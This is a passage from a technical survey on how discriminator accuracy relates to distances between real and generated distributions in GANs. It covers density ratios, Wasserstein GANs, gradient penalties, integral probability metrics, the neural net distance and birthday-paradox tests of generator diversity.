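| All-or-nothing | (0.3, 0.7, 0) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) | 65% | 79% | 93% | 0.208 | infinite |
| Even | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.35, 0.65) | 65% | 70% | 90% | 0.046 | 0.186 |

A classifier that always answers "generated" is right 70% of the time when 30% of the samples are real, and 90% of the time when 10% are. In the even pair, the best classifier can't beat this at either frequency, because no single picture is strong enough evidence to outweigh the rarity of real samples. In the all-or-nothing pair, the best classifier always does better, because some pictures occur only in the real data and it can label them correctly however rare they are.

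The KL weight also explains why KL is infinite here. For the all-or-nothing pair, g(π) is 0.3π up to π = ½. Multiplied by the KL weight, it grows like 0.3/π near zero, and the area under that curve is infinite. With the JS weight, the product stays finite. Reid and Williamson argue that KL is hard to estimate because its weight is so steep near zero, which makes its value depend heavily on classification problems in which real samples almost never occur.

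An accuracy of 65% therefore implies that KL(p‖q) is at least about 0.184, but sets no upper limit. Where it falls in that range matters to someone who cares whether a generator leaves out rare kinds of pictures. Measuring the best accuracy at several class frequencies narrows the range, and Reid and Williamson derive the tightest lower bound that such measurements allow. A single optimal discriminator D* is enough to find the best accuracy at every frequency, because when a share π of the samples is real, the best rule is to call a sample x real if D*(x) is above 1 − π.

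### Recovering the density ratio

D* contains this curve because it contains the density ratio. Since D* = p/(p + q),

D*(x)/(1 − D*(x)) = p(x)/q(x)

In the graded pair, D* is 5/7 for the cat, which gives a ratio of 2.5. Weighting each generated picture by its ratio can correct the generator's mistakes. Only 20% of the generated pictures show the cat, but counting each of them 2.5 times raises the cat's share to 50%, as in the real data. The same weights correct the average of any other property of the pictures.

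Researchers also use this formula outside GANs. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it at each noise level of a diffusion model, assuming the discriminator is optimal. In physics, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) uses it to compare simulated observations with a reference distribution. The physicists don't assume the classifier is optimal, so they rescale the ratio to average 1 under the reference distribution, as a true ratio must, and check whether the classifier's probabilities are calibrated. They also correct for class frequencies, because a training set with twice as many samples from p as from q makes the raw ratio twice as large as it should be.

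These checks matter because the ratio D/(1 − D) is far more sensitive to errors in D than accuracy is. If D is 0.999 where it should be 0.99, the ratio rises from 99 to 999, but the sample is labelled "real" either way. Near D = ½, an error of the same size changes the ratio by less than 4%.

The worst errors occur where one distribution is rarely sampled. Suppose one kind of picture makes up 10% of the real data and 0.01% of the generated data, so the true ratio is 1,000. A training set with 1,000 samples of each will have about 100 real pictures of this kind and, nine times out of ten, no generated ones. A true ratio of a million would most likely produce similar counts. The classifier's estimate of the ratio then depends on its architecture and how long it trained.

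Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, found this problem even with one-dimensional normal distributions. They trained a small network on 1,000 samples from each of two distributions, and it could greatly underestimate the ratio where q was close to zero. Networks of this type extrapolate linearly beyond their data, while the ratio of two normal densities with equal variance grows exponentially.

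Xu and colleagues recommend estimating 2p/(p + q) instead, which stays between 0 and 2. This equals 2D*, so they keep the discriminator's output without converting it. The numbers are more stable, and their estimates improved substantially, though some error remained. The change can't supply the missing information, because ratios of 1,000 and a million become 1.998 and 1.999998, which are nearly equal.

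*Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) estimates ratios without a classifier, by tracking how each density changes along a path from data to noise. Its log ratios also explode when two distributions share little support, so the problem isn't specific to classifiers. The paper suggests plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for each set of samples. If the histograms don't overlap, the ratios are probably unreliable.

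*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the sciences that use such ratios and distinguishes three degrees of failure. When the overlap is thin, the ratio exists but has no upper limit, and estimates of it can vary wildly. If q gives zero probability to something that p produces, as in the all-or-nothing pair, samples can at best bound the corrected averages, because no weight can restore a picture that the generator never makes. If p and q lie on separate thin surfaces, there is no ratio to estimate.

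One measure of overlap in the survey is ∫ min(p, q), which equals 1 − TV. It is 0.7 for all three pairs in the table, although their largest ratios are 2.5, infinity and 1.86. Like accuracy, it does not reflect these differences, because it is accuracy on another scale.

For sequences, the survey recommends checking the average squared ratio under q, which determines how noisy the corrected averages are. This value is 1.63 for the graded pair and 1.63 to the tenth power, or about 132, for a sequence of ten independent pictures. By a common rule of thumb, corrected averages from 1,000 generated sequences are then only about as precise as averages from eight real ones, even though each picture on its own is hard to classify.

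## The second view: accuracy measures overlap, and distance needs the geometry of the space

A best achievable accuracy a* of 100% means that some rule separates real samples from generated ones without error. Such a rule can exist whether the two kinds of sample are far apart or almost identical. The second view is therefore that accuracy measures only how much the real distribution p and the generated distribution q overlap, and that a distance between them must also depend on how far apart individual samples are. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) made this case for GANs in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, where they expect the overlap to almost always be zero.

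### Why a perfect discriminator exists

The clothing generator has only 100 random inputs, so its outputs fill no volume in the space of 784-pixel pictures. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that this holds for ordinary neural networks with fewer inputs than outputs. The proof is needed because some continuous functions can map a few numbers onto a space of more dimensions. The Peano curve, for example, passes through every point of a square.

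The proof is easiest for networks with rectifiers, units that replace negative numbers with zero. Once we fix which rectifiers output zero, the network is a linear map plus a shift, so it sends the noise to a flat piece with at most 100 dimensions. There are finitely many combinations of rectifiers that can output zero, so all the pictures lie on finitely many such pieces, which together have zero volume in 784 dimensions.

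No such proof exists for the real data, so Arjovsky and Bottou rely on earlier evidence that real data concentrate on a low-dimensional surface.

Suppose first that the two supports lie in closed, bounded sets separated by a gap of width δ. We can then build a perfect discriminator in three steps.

1. Thicken each set by δ/3 in every direction. The thickened sets still don't touch.
2. Let D be 1 on the thickened real set and 0 on the thickened generated set, with a smooth transition in between.
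3. D now labels every sample correctly. It is also constant in a small ball around each sample, so its gradient there is zero.

A perfect discriminator still exists if the supports lie on surfaces that cross. Two curves in a plane typically cross at single points, and two sheets in a room cross along a line. The crossing has fewer dimensions than either surface, so a sample lands on it with probability zero, as long as neither distribution puts positive probability on sets of lower dimension than its surface. Any real sample off the crossing has a small ball around it with no generated samples in it, and D can be 1 on that ball.

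The theorem does not cover surfaces that coincide over some region or touch without properly crossing. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that if the two surfaces are shifted independently at random, however slightly, then with probability 1 they do neither. Such shifts are a plausible model of an imperfect generator, although training is meant to make the surfaces coincide, which the theorem does not cover. If p and q matched exactly, a* would be 50%. After a tiny random shift, a* would be 100%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) would be log 2, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) would be infinite in both directions.

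### What a perfect discriminator does to training

The generator learns from the slope of D at the generated samples, and a perfect discriminator is flat there. A trained D only approximates the perfect one, D*, so Arjovsky and Bottou asked how much slope remains. Let ε be an upper limit, at every point of the space, on the error in D's value plus the error in its slope. Let M be an upper limit on how strongly the generated pictures respond to the generator's parameters (as a root mean square). Then the gradient of the minimax loss, log(1 − D(G(z))), has a length below

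M · ε/(1 − ε)

The proof uses the chain rule to write each generated sample's contribution to the gradient as the slope of D times the derivative of the picture with respect to the parameters, divided by 1 − D. D* and its slope are both 0 at these samples, so the slope of D is below ε and 1 − D is above 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 1% of M.

If the surfaces cross, the gradient may still vanish, but this theorem doesn't prove it. D* jumps from 1 to 0 at the crossing, and a continuous network can't reproduce that jump, so ε can't fall below ½ and the theorem's bound on the gradient can't fall below M.

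Arjovsky and Bottou also trained DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN for images, for 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data. At each point they froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even with the generator trained for 25 passes, whose samples were remarkably good. As the discriminator trained, the gradient of the minimax loss shrank, by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 steps.

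With the non-saturating loss, −log D(G(z)), the gradient instead grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except once the GAN had converged. Updates that used this gradient made the samples clearly worse. To explain this, Arjovsky and Bottou modelled the errors in D and in its slope as independent random noise, which gives updates with infinite variance. They conceded that the independence assumption is too strong.

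The experiment shows that a network can easily come close to perfect accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the supports have zero volume. Suppose two normal distributions in 10,000 dimensions are equally spread in every direction, and their means differ by 0.08 standard deviations in each dimension. The distance between the means is then 8 standard deviations, so a* is Φ(4), or 99.997%, even though both distributions have positive density everywhere. The finite training set could also explain the result, since a large enough network can separate any two finite samples.

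### Two parallel lines

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

W(p, q) = inf over γ of E[‖x − y‖]

Here γ is a transport plan, a way of pairing real samples x with generated samples y so that the x's follow p and the y's follow q. The distance between p and q is the smallest average distance between paired samples over all such plans.

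Arjovsky and colleagues, who introduced the Wasserstein GAN, compared the Wasserstein distance with other distances on a simple example. The real samples are points (0, z) in the plane, with z uniform between 0 and 1, so they form a vertical line segment. The generator has one parameter, θ, and outputs points (θ, z), which form a parallel segment.

| Offset θ | a* | Total variation distance, TV | JS | Wasserstein distance |
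|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A classifier can separate the two distributions perfectly using only the horizontal coordinate, however small the offset θ. The Wasserstein distance between them is |θ|. The best transport plan moves every point straight across, and no plan can move the points less on average because each point in one distribution is at least |θ| from every point in the other. This distance falls steadily as the generator improves, while the other measures stay at their maximum until the match is exact.

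Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this smoothness holds for any ordinary feedforward generator whose noise has a finite average length. W changes continuously with the generator's parameters and has a derivative almost everywhere. JS and KL lack this guarantee. On a bounded space, W goes to zero whenever TV or JS does, but W can also go to zero when they do not, as in the parallel lines example.

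The same contrast appears in the cat, dog and horse example, which has no thin surfaces. Turning q into p means moving a probability of 0.3 from the horse to the cat, so W is 0.3 times the distance between those two pictures. The best accuracy is 65% whatever that distance is.

But the second view depends on a choice of distance between pictures, and this is a weak point. The usual choice is the straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. If a 28-by-28 picture has black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, swapping the colours gives a picture that looks almost the same. But every pixel has changed by the maximum amount, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the distance is 28, the largest possible. Accuracy avoids this problem because it ignores distances between pictures.

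### Blurring both distributions

One remedy keeps the ordinary discriminator and adds random noise to every sample it receives, real or generated. The noise spreads each thin surface over the whole space, so both distributions have densities and overlap. For the parallel lines, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. Only the horizontal coordinate tells the classes apart, and its two distributions are now bell curves θ/σ standard deviations apart, which gives

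a* = Φ(θ/2σ)

With θ = 0.1, this accuracy is above 99.999% for σ = 0.01, 69% for σ = 0.1 and 52% for σ = 1. The lines are the same distance apart in each case, so the accuracy now depends on the experimenter's choice of noise. Arjovsky and Bottou raised this objection to measuring similarity by the JS divergence between the noisy distributions, writing that it "is not an intrinsic measure" of the original pair.

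Noise is easier to defend as a training method. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that, with noise added, the gradient moves each generated sample towards nearby real ones and away from places with too many generated samples. The generator's update must use noisy samples too. Otherwise D's errors on the generator's surface, which has zero volume, don't affect D's loss, and the generator can lower its own loss by producing meaningless pictures where those errors occur. With noise, the engineer can train D to its optimum without losing the gradient, then reduce the noise step by step.

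Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the noisy JS limits the original Wasserstein distance:

W(p, q) ≤ 2√V + 2C · √JS(noisy p, noisy q)

V is the average squared length of the noise, and C is the diameter of a ball that contains all the noisy samples. The proof has three steps.

1. Adding noise moves a sample by √V or less on average. Moving from p to noisy p, and from noisy q back to q, therefore costs at most 2√V.
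2. The Wasserstein distance between the noisy distributions is at most C times their TV.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on TV in terms of KL, shows that this TV is at most 2√JS.

Stopping after step 2 gives a tighter bound that uses accuracy directly: W(p, q) ≤ 2√V + C(2a* − 1), where a* is the best possible accuracy on noisy samples. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so it must be cut off at some length for C to be finite.

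Both versions of the bound are loose on the parallel lines. With θ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the term 2√V alone is 0.28, nearly three times the true distance, and the version with JS gives an upper bound on W that is larger than 0.9.

A limit from below works much better here. Mariucci and Reiß (2017), in *Wasserstein and total variation distance between marginals of Lévy processes*, used the fact that the TV between two distributions with the same added noise is at most a multiple of their Wasserstein distance. For Gaussian noise the multiple is easy to find. Pair the samples by the cheapest transport plan. Noise turns each pair, at a distance d, into two bell curves whose TV is at most d/(σ√(2π)). Averaging over the pairs and rearranging gives

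W(p, q) ≥ σ√(2π) · (2a* − 1)

| Noise σ | Best accuracy on noisy samples | Guaranteed minimum of W | True W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 99.999% | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.100 | 0.1 |

A high accuracy therefore proves some distance between the distributions if it stays high after noise of a known width is added. Any trained classifier can provide this proof, because its true accuracy never exceeds a*. However, the best guarantees come from accuracies close to chance, which take many test samples to measure precisely. At σ = 1, the accuracy is only 2 points above 50%, and reducing the standard error to 0.2 points takes about 62,500 test samples.

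### The Wasserstein GAN

Nobody can search through all transport plans for photographs. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem about optimal transport, replaces that search with a search over functions:

W(p, q) = sup over 1-Lipschitz f of E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if |f(x) − f(y)| is never larger than ‖x − y‖, so its slope never exceeds 1. The easy half of the theorem is that the difference between the two averages of f can't exceed the average distance travelled under any transport plan, because that difference equals the average of f(x) − f(y) over the plan's pairs. The harder half is that the best f makes the difference equal to the smallest average distance any plan can achieve. On the parallel lines, with θ positive, the best f is minus the horizontal coordinate. It averages 0 on the line of real data and −θ on the line of generated data, a difference of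 θ.

In a Wasserstein GAN, f is a neural network, the critic. One round of the algorithm of Arjovsky and colleagues, with their default settings, goes like this:

1. Draw 64 real samples and 64 generated ones.
2. Change the critic's weights to raise its average score on the real samples minus its average score on the generated ones.
3. Clip the weights, which means setting any weight above 0.01 to 0.01 and any weight below −0.01 to −0.01. Do steps 1 to 3 five times.
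4. Draw new noise and change the generator to raise the critic's average score on generated samples.

Clipping keeps the critic's slope below a constant K that depends on the architecture and that nobody calculates in practice. The critic's result is at best an estimate of K times W, so results from different critics are not comparable. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope, because a wide clipping range makes the weights slow to reach their limits and a narrow one can make gradients vanish in deep networks. They still used it because it was simple and already worked well.

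Because the critic doesn't become flat as it improves, Arjovsky and colleagues recommend training it to its optimum, where the theory gives the true gradient of W. In their tests on 64-by-64 pictures of bedrooms, the critic's estimate of W fell as the samples improved and stayed constant in a run where training failed. With an ordinary GAN, the estimate of JS often stayed near log 2, even while DCGAN's samples were improving.

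The method also worked with poor architectures. A generator without batch normalisation (a rescaling step that stabilises training) and with the same number of filters in every layer learned nothing in an ordinary GAN but still produced usable samples in a Wasserstein GAN. These comparisons were made by eye, and a training curve can be useful even if the critic doesn't compute W accurately.

### From clipping to a gradient penalty

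In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained critics with clipped weights to their optimum on small artificial datasets, using real data plus Gaussian noise as a fixed substitute for the generator's output. The critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the shape of the data. In a 12-layer critic, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer, depending on the clipping range.

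Their replacement leaves the weights free and adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], with λ = 10

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. The target slope is 1 because the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the line between a real sample and the generated sample paired with it by the transport plan with the shortest average distance. But nobody knows that plan, so the algorithm pairs samples at random, and the penalty also pushes the slope toward 1 at points where the best critic need not have that slope.

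*On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) proposes penalising only slopes above 1, which is all that the duality theorem needs. It reports more stable training and less sensitivity to λ. Gulrajani and colleagues had found the two-sided version, which also penalises slopes below 1, slightly better in early trials but didn't investigate the difference fully. Neither version guarantees the limit on the slope, because the penalty acts only at the sampled points. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that this leaves large parts of the space unchecked.

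The penalty made training far more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 architectures at random and trained each one twice on small ImageNet photographs, once as an ordinary GAN and once with the gradient penalty. They counted a run as a success if its Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality, passed a threshold. With a threshold of 5, both versions succeeded for 42 architectures, only the penalty version succeeded for 147, only the ordinary GAN succeeded for none, and both failed for 11.

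Gulrajani and colleagues' method made training more stable, but with equivalent architectures its image quality was comparable to the ordinary GAN's, and it took longer than DCGAN to converge on CIFAR-10. Their experiment does not establish that the Wasserstein distance caused the improvement. A penalty on the discriminator's slope also made training work when Tavasoli Naeini and colleagues trained a discriminator directly on accuracy, so the smoother discriminator may matter more than the distance it is supposed to compute.

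### Height limits and slope limits

Replacing the 1-Lipschitz functions in the duality formula with another class F gives an integral probability metric:

d_F(p, q) = sup over f in F of |E_p[f(x)] − E_q[f(x)]|

TV belongs to this family. Its functions can take any value between 0 and 1, with no limit on how abruptly they change. The Wasserstein distance limits the slope of f but not its values, and the Dudley metric limits both jointly.

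The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two samples are. F consists of the functions built from the kernel that have a norm of at most 1. The best f in this class has an explicit formula, so there is no critic to train. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two real samples, plus the average similarity between two generated samples, minus twice the average similarity between a real sample and a generated one.

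For the parallel lines, these metrics take the following values.

| Metric | Limit on f | θ = 0.1 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | height between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | slope at most 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Dudley | largest absolute value plus slope at most 1 | 0.095 | 1.67 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1 | kernel norm at most 1 | 0.096 | 1.36 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 0.01 | kernel norm at most 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

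With a wide kernel, MMD behaves like the Wasserstein distance when the lines are close together and levels off when they are far apart. With a narrow kernel, it has already leveled off at θ = 0.1, because the kernel treats any two points on different lines as completely dissimilar. Arjovsky and colleagues warned that MMD with a narrow kernel may nearly saturate, as TV does. Computing MMD exactly also takes time proportional to the square of the number of samples.

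*On Integral Probability Metrics, ϕ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) proved that TV is the only non-trivial distance, up to a constant factor, that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. It also connected integral probability metrics to classification. Suppose a classifier outputs a score f(x) and has a loss of −f(x) on a real sample and f(x) on a generated one. The lowest total loss it can reach with functions from F is −d_F(p, q). So the Wasserstein distance also measures how well a classifier can perform when its output can't change abruptly between similar samples.

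The choice of F also affects what we can estimate from finite samples. Two finite samples from continuous distributions almost never share a point, so the TV between the samples is 1 even if p and q are equal. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that on a bounded space of finite dimension, the Wasserstein distance between the samples converges to the distance between p and q as the samples grow. They compute the distance between the samples with a linear program that has one unknown score per sample point.

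Newer divergences combine reweighting with transport. Birmpa and Hall (2026), in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling*, describe a family called (f, Γ)-divergences, where Γ is a class of discriminators:

inf over r of {d_Γ(p, r) + D_f(r‖q)}

The intermediate distribution r is a reweighted version of q. The f-divergence measures the reweighting, and the integral probability metric measures the remaining difference between r and p. The total is never larger than either distance on its own. For the parallel lines, KL is infinite, but the combination of KL with 1-Lipschitz functions is |θ|, because setting r equal to q makes the KL term zero and leaves only the distance between the lines. Proximal optimal transport divergences work similarly, with a factor that weights the reweighting term relative to the transport term.

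### What accuracy still implies about distance

Accuracy and the Wasserstein distance are not unrelated. On a space where no two points are more than C apart,

W(p, q) ≤ C · TV = C(2a* − 1)

*On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) gives a short proof that W is at most C times TV. Some transport plan moves only a share of the probability equal to TV, and that share travels at most C. For 28-by-28 pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1, C is 28, so W is at most 0.56 if a* is 51% and at most 8.4 if a* is 65%.

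As accuracy falls towards chance, W is guaranteed to approach 0 only if the space is bounded. Gibbs and Su cite an example in which p puts all its probability at 0, while q puts 1/n at the point n and the rest at 0. For n = 100, the best accuracy is only 50.5%, yet W is 1 for every n. If the distant point were at n² instead, W would be n and would grow without limit as the accuracy fell towards chance. Pixel values have a fixed range, so this problem doesn't arise for pictures, but it may for other kinds of data.

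The other direction has no such guarantee on a continuous space, and the parallel lines are not the only counterexample. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 with the density 1 + sin(2πnx), a ripple with n waves. The supports overlap completely. The TV is 1/π for every n, so a* is always about 66%. But W is 1/(2πn), because the probability has less far to move as the waves get narrower. With one wave W is 0.16, and with 100 waves it is 0.0016.

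For digital pictures, W does have a lower bound in terms of TV, because pixels take finitely many values. Gibbs and Su prove that on a finite set, W is at least TV times the smallest distance between two different points. With 256 grey levels, that distance is 1/255. An a* of 100% therefore means that W is between about 0.004 and 28, so the pictures could differ by one grey level in one pixel or have nothing in common.

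The useful half of the diameter bound is hard to apply because a trained classifier gives only a lower bound on a*. An accuracy of 51% on photographs would show that W is at most 0.02 times the diameter only if no other classifier could do better.

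## The third view: a discriminator measures only the differences its class of functions can detect

Nobody can try every possible classifier, so the third view defines the distance between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q using one fixed class of classifiers, such as all networks with a given architecture. The distance is the difference between p and q that the best classifier in that class can detect.

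The class of functions affects the measured distance even in the cat, dog and horse example, where the best achievable accuracy a* is 65%. Suppose every classifier in the class can only recognise whether a picture shows a dog. Dogs make up 30% of both the real and the generated pictures, so each classifier's accuracy is 50% however it assigns the labels, and the distance between p and q for this class is zero.

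### An older version from domain adaptation

In domain adaptation, engineers train a system on one kind of data and use it on another, and want to know in advance how well it will do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used the distance

d_H(p, q) = 2 · sup over h in H of |p(h = 1) − q(h = 1)|

where H is a class of classifiers that output 0 or 1. If H contained every classifier, this would be twice the total variation distance (TV). To estimate it, take equally many samples of each kind, train a member of H to tell them apart, and compute

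2(1 − 2 · error)

where the error is the share of wrong labels. An accuracy of a gives 2(2a − 1), so the rule is the one that links a* to TV, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Ben-David and colleagues compared financial news with abstracts of biomedical papers, using linear classifiers and three ways of describing each word and its context.

| Description of each word | Estimated distance | Implied accuracy | Tagging errors |
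|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million yes-or-no features | 1.796 | 94.9% | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of them | 0.223 | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| 200 combinations learned from both kinds of text | 0.211 | 55.3% | 21.6% |

In the top row, the error was (1 − 1.796/2)/2, or 5.1%. The texts are the same in every row, so the drop in accuracy from 95% to 55% comes entirely from changes in the classifier's input. The last column gives the errors of a part-of-speech tagger trained on financial news and applied to the abstracts. The random combinations bring the two kinds of text close together, but they also discard information the tagger needs.

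*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons for restricting the class. TV counts differences that don't matter to someone who will only ever use classifiers from H. Also, nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, whereas the restricted distance comes with a guarantee. With m samples of each kind, the true value exceeds the value on the samples by at most

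4 · √((v log 2m + log(2/δ))/m)

with probability 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on 200 features, v is 201. With 500,000 words of each kind and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.30, which is larger than the estimate of 0.211 itself. The guarantee is very cautious, but the margin shrinks as the samples grow, whatever the distributions are.

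### Why samples are a poor guide to the usual distances

Arora, Ge and colleagues applied this idea to GANs in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017). They started from the fact that training compares samples from p and q, while the first two views concern p and q themselves.

Let p be a Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1/d in each, so that a typical sample has length 1, and let q be the distribution that gives probability 1/m to each of m samples from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q is log 2, its maximum, because m points have zero volume. The Wasserstein distance between them is at least 1.1 unless m is exponentially large in d.

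The reason is that independent samples in many dimensions are almost always about √2 apart. In 784 dimensions, the probability that two samples are within 1.2 of each other is below one in 100 million. With 60,000 points, a new sample has less than a 0.04% chance of being within 1.2 of any point, so nearly all the probability has to move farther than 1.2. A generator that always output the centre of the Gaussian would have a Wasserstein distance of only about 1, which is a better score than 60,000 genuine samples would get.

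This causes errors in both directions in GAN training. Even if the generator is perfect, the JS divergence between a real sample and a generated sample is log 2, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. If the generator repeats its training set, the distance between the samples is close to zero, although the distance between the distributions is above 1. Choosing a generator by these distances, computed exactly but only on samples, would therefore favour the one that memorises over the perfect one.

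In high dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between samples approaches the distance between the underlying distributions only when the number of samples is extremely large. Adding noise helps only if the noise is large. Arora and colleagues proved that if the noise's width, relative to the Gaussian's, is less than a small constant divided by √(log m), the JS divergence between two samples of m points from the same Gaussian stays within 1/m of log 2.

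### The neural net distance

Wasserstein GANs nevertheless train well, and Arora and colleagues explain this by what the critic really computes. It doesn't search all functions with limited slope, only those that its architecture can represent. They define the neural net distance accordingly:

d_F(p, q) = sup over D in F of |E_p[D(x)] − E_q[D(x)]|

F is the set of functions with values between 0 and 1 that a network with n adjustable parameters can represent. If a classifier calls x real with probability D(x), its accuracy a satisfies 2a − 1 = E_p[D] − E_q[D]. Therefore, if F contains 1 − D whenever it contains D, the neural net distance is 2a − 1 for the most accurate classifier in F, just as TV is 2a* − 1 for the best of all classifiers. Replacing D by log D in the averages gives the corresponding version of the original GAN loss.

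Unlike JS and the Wasserstein distance, the neural net distance generalises, meaning that its value on samples tracks its true value. The theorem holds if the number m of samples from each distribution is at least

c · n · log(Ln/ε)/ε²

where c is a constant and L limits how fast D's output changes with its parameters. With overwhelming probability, the distance between the samples is then within ε of the distance between the distributions. The proof is a covering argument.

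1. Fix one discriminator. The probability that its average output on m samples differs from its true average by more than ε/4 falls exponentially in ε²m.
2. Choose a finite grid of parameter settings so fine that every possible setting is within ε/(8L) of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is at most about n log(Ln/ε).
3. Add up the failure probabilities over the whole grid. If m is as large as the theorem requires, the total is still tiny, so the sample averages are accurate for every discriminator on the grid at once.
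4. Any other discriminator has a neighbour on the grid whose output differs from its own by at most ε/8 everywhere. Moving to the neighbour and back costs ε/8 on the samples and ε/8 on the distribution, so the total error is at most ε/2.

The same argument applies to the generated samples and adds another ε/2. It also applies to a whole training run that reuses the same real pictures, because the part about real pictures doesn't depend on the generator.

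The theorem's weak point is the number of samples it requires. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 100 million pictures, before including the constant and the logarithm. BigGAN's discriminators cannot have met this condition, since their average outputs on training photographs and on new ones were far apart. The theorem explains how a discriminator of modest size could measure a real difference between distributions from samples, but it doesn't show that the large discriminators in use do so.

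### A generator with few outputs

The same theorem applies to a generator that outputs only m pictures drawn at random from p, each equally often, with m as above. Its neural net distance from p is at most ε. So about n/ε² distinct pictures, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to limit the accuracy of every discriminator with n parameters. At ε = 0.1, the limit is 55%. But if p is continuous, a* is 100%, because a classifier with a list of the m pictures would make no errors.

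Training the discriminator on more real pictures doesn't help, because it is limited by its number of parameters. A search for copied training images wouldn't reveal the generator's lack of variety either, since its m pictures need not be among them. Arora and colleagues suggest that a small neural net distance may be enough for pictures to look realistic, if human vision works like a network of moderate size. In that case, a person looking at samples one by one would also miss the lack of variety.

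### Counting distinct outputs

The theorem shows that such a generator can exist, but training might never produce one. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, looked for the problem in trained GANs with a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 days, because 23 people form 253 pairs. Similarly, if a generator has N equally likely outputs, a batch of s samples contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). The test goes like this:

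1. Draw a batch of s samples from the generator.
2. Let a program pick the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any of them are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches, and find the s at which half of the batches contain a duplicate.

Arora and Zhang then estimate N as s². The exact formula gives about 0.72 s², so their figures, if anything, overstate the generators' diversity.

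| Generator | Training pictures | Batch size s | Estimated distinct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 200,000 faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| Mixture of three DCGANs | 200,000 faces | 400 | 160,000 |
| ALI, which also trains an encoder | 200,000 faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | CIFAR-10 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes or ships | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 250,000 |

DCGAN thus produced fewer distinct faces than it had trained on. It hadn't simply memorised its training images, because the duplicates differed clearly from the most similar ones. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, keeping everything else fixed. The number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator and then levelled off, roughly as expected from the theorem.

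A generator with continuous noise has infinitely many outputs, so "duplicate" here means two pictures that look the same to a person. Duplicates can be common even when N, the number of distinct pictures, is huge, if some pictures are much more likely than others. For example, if one picture has a probability of 10% and the rest are all different, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate about 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness would itself be a failure. The test was inconclusive on pictures of bedrooms, where the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted images with the same noise pattern. That pattern appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

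Later users have sometimes made the results look better than they are. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports a diversity of three times the size of its training set, compared with 0.8 times for DCGAN. But its training set had only 20,000 faces, so the estimate is 60,000 distinct faces, fewer than DCGAN's 160,000. The paper also used a face-recognition network instead of human inspection to identify duplicates, so even these two estimates are hard to compare.

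### When a small neural net distance is enough

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, call a class of discriminators discriminative if a neural net distance of zero implies that p and q are equal. Even a class as small as the single neurons max(w·x + b, 0) is discriminative. If every neuron has the same average under p and q, then so does every weighted sum of neurons. Such sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded space, so every continuous function also has the same average under p and q, which implies that p and q are equal.

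In practice the neural net distance is never exactly zero, so the size of the weights matters. If g is a weighted sum of discriminators and the absolute values of the weights add up to 5, then the averages of g under p and q differ by at most 5 times the neural net distance. Larger discriminators give stronger guarantees because they need less total weight to build the same g.

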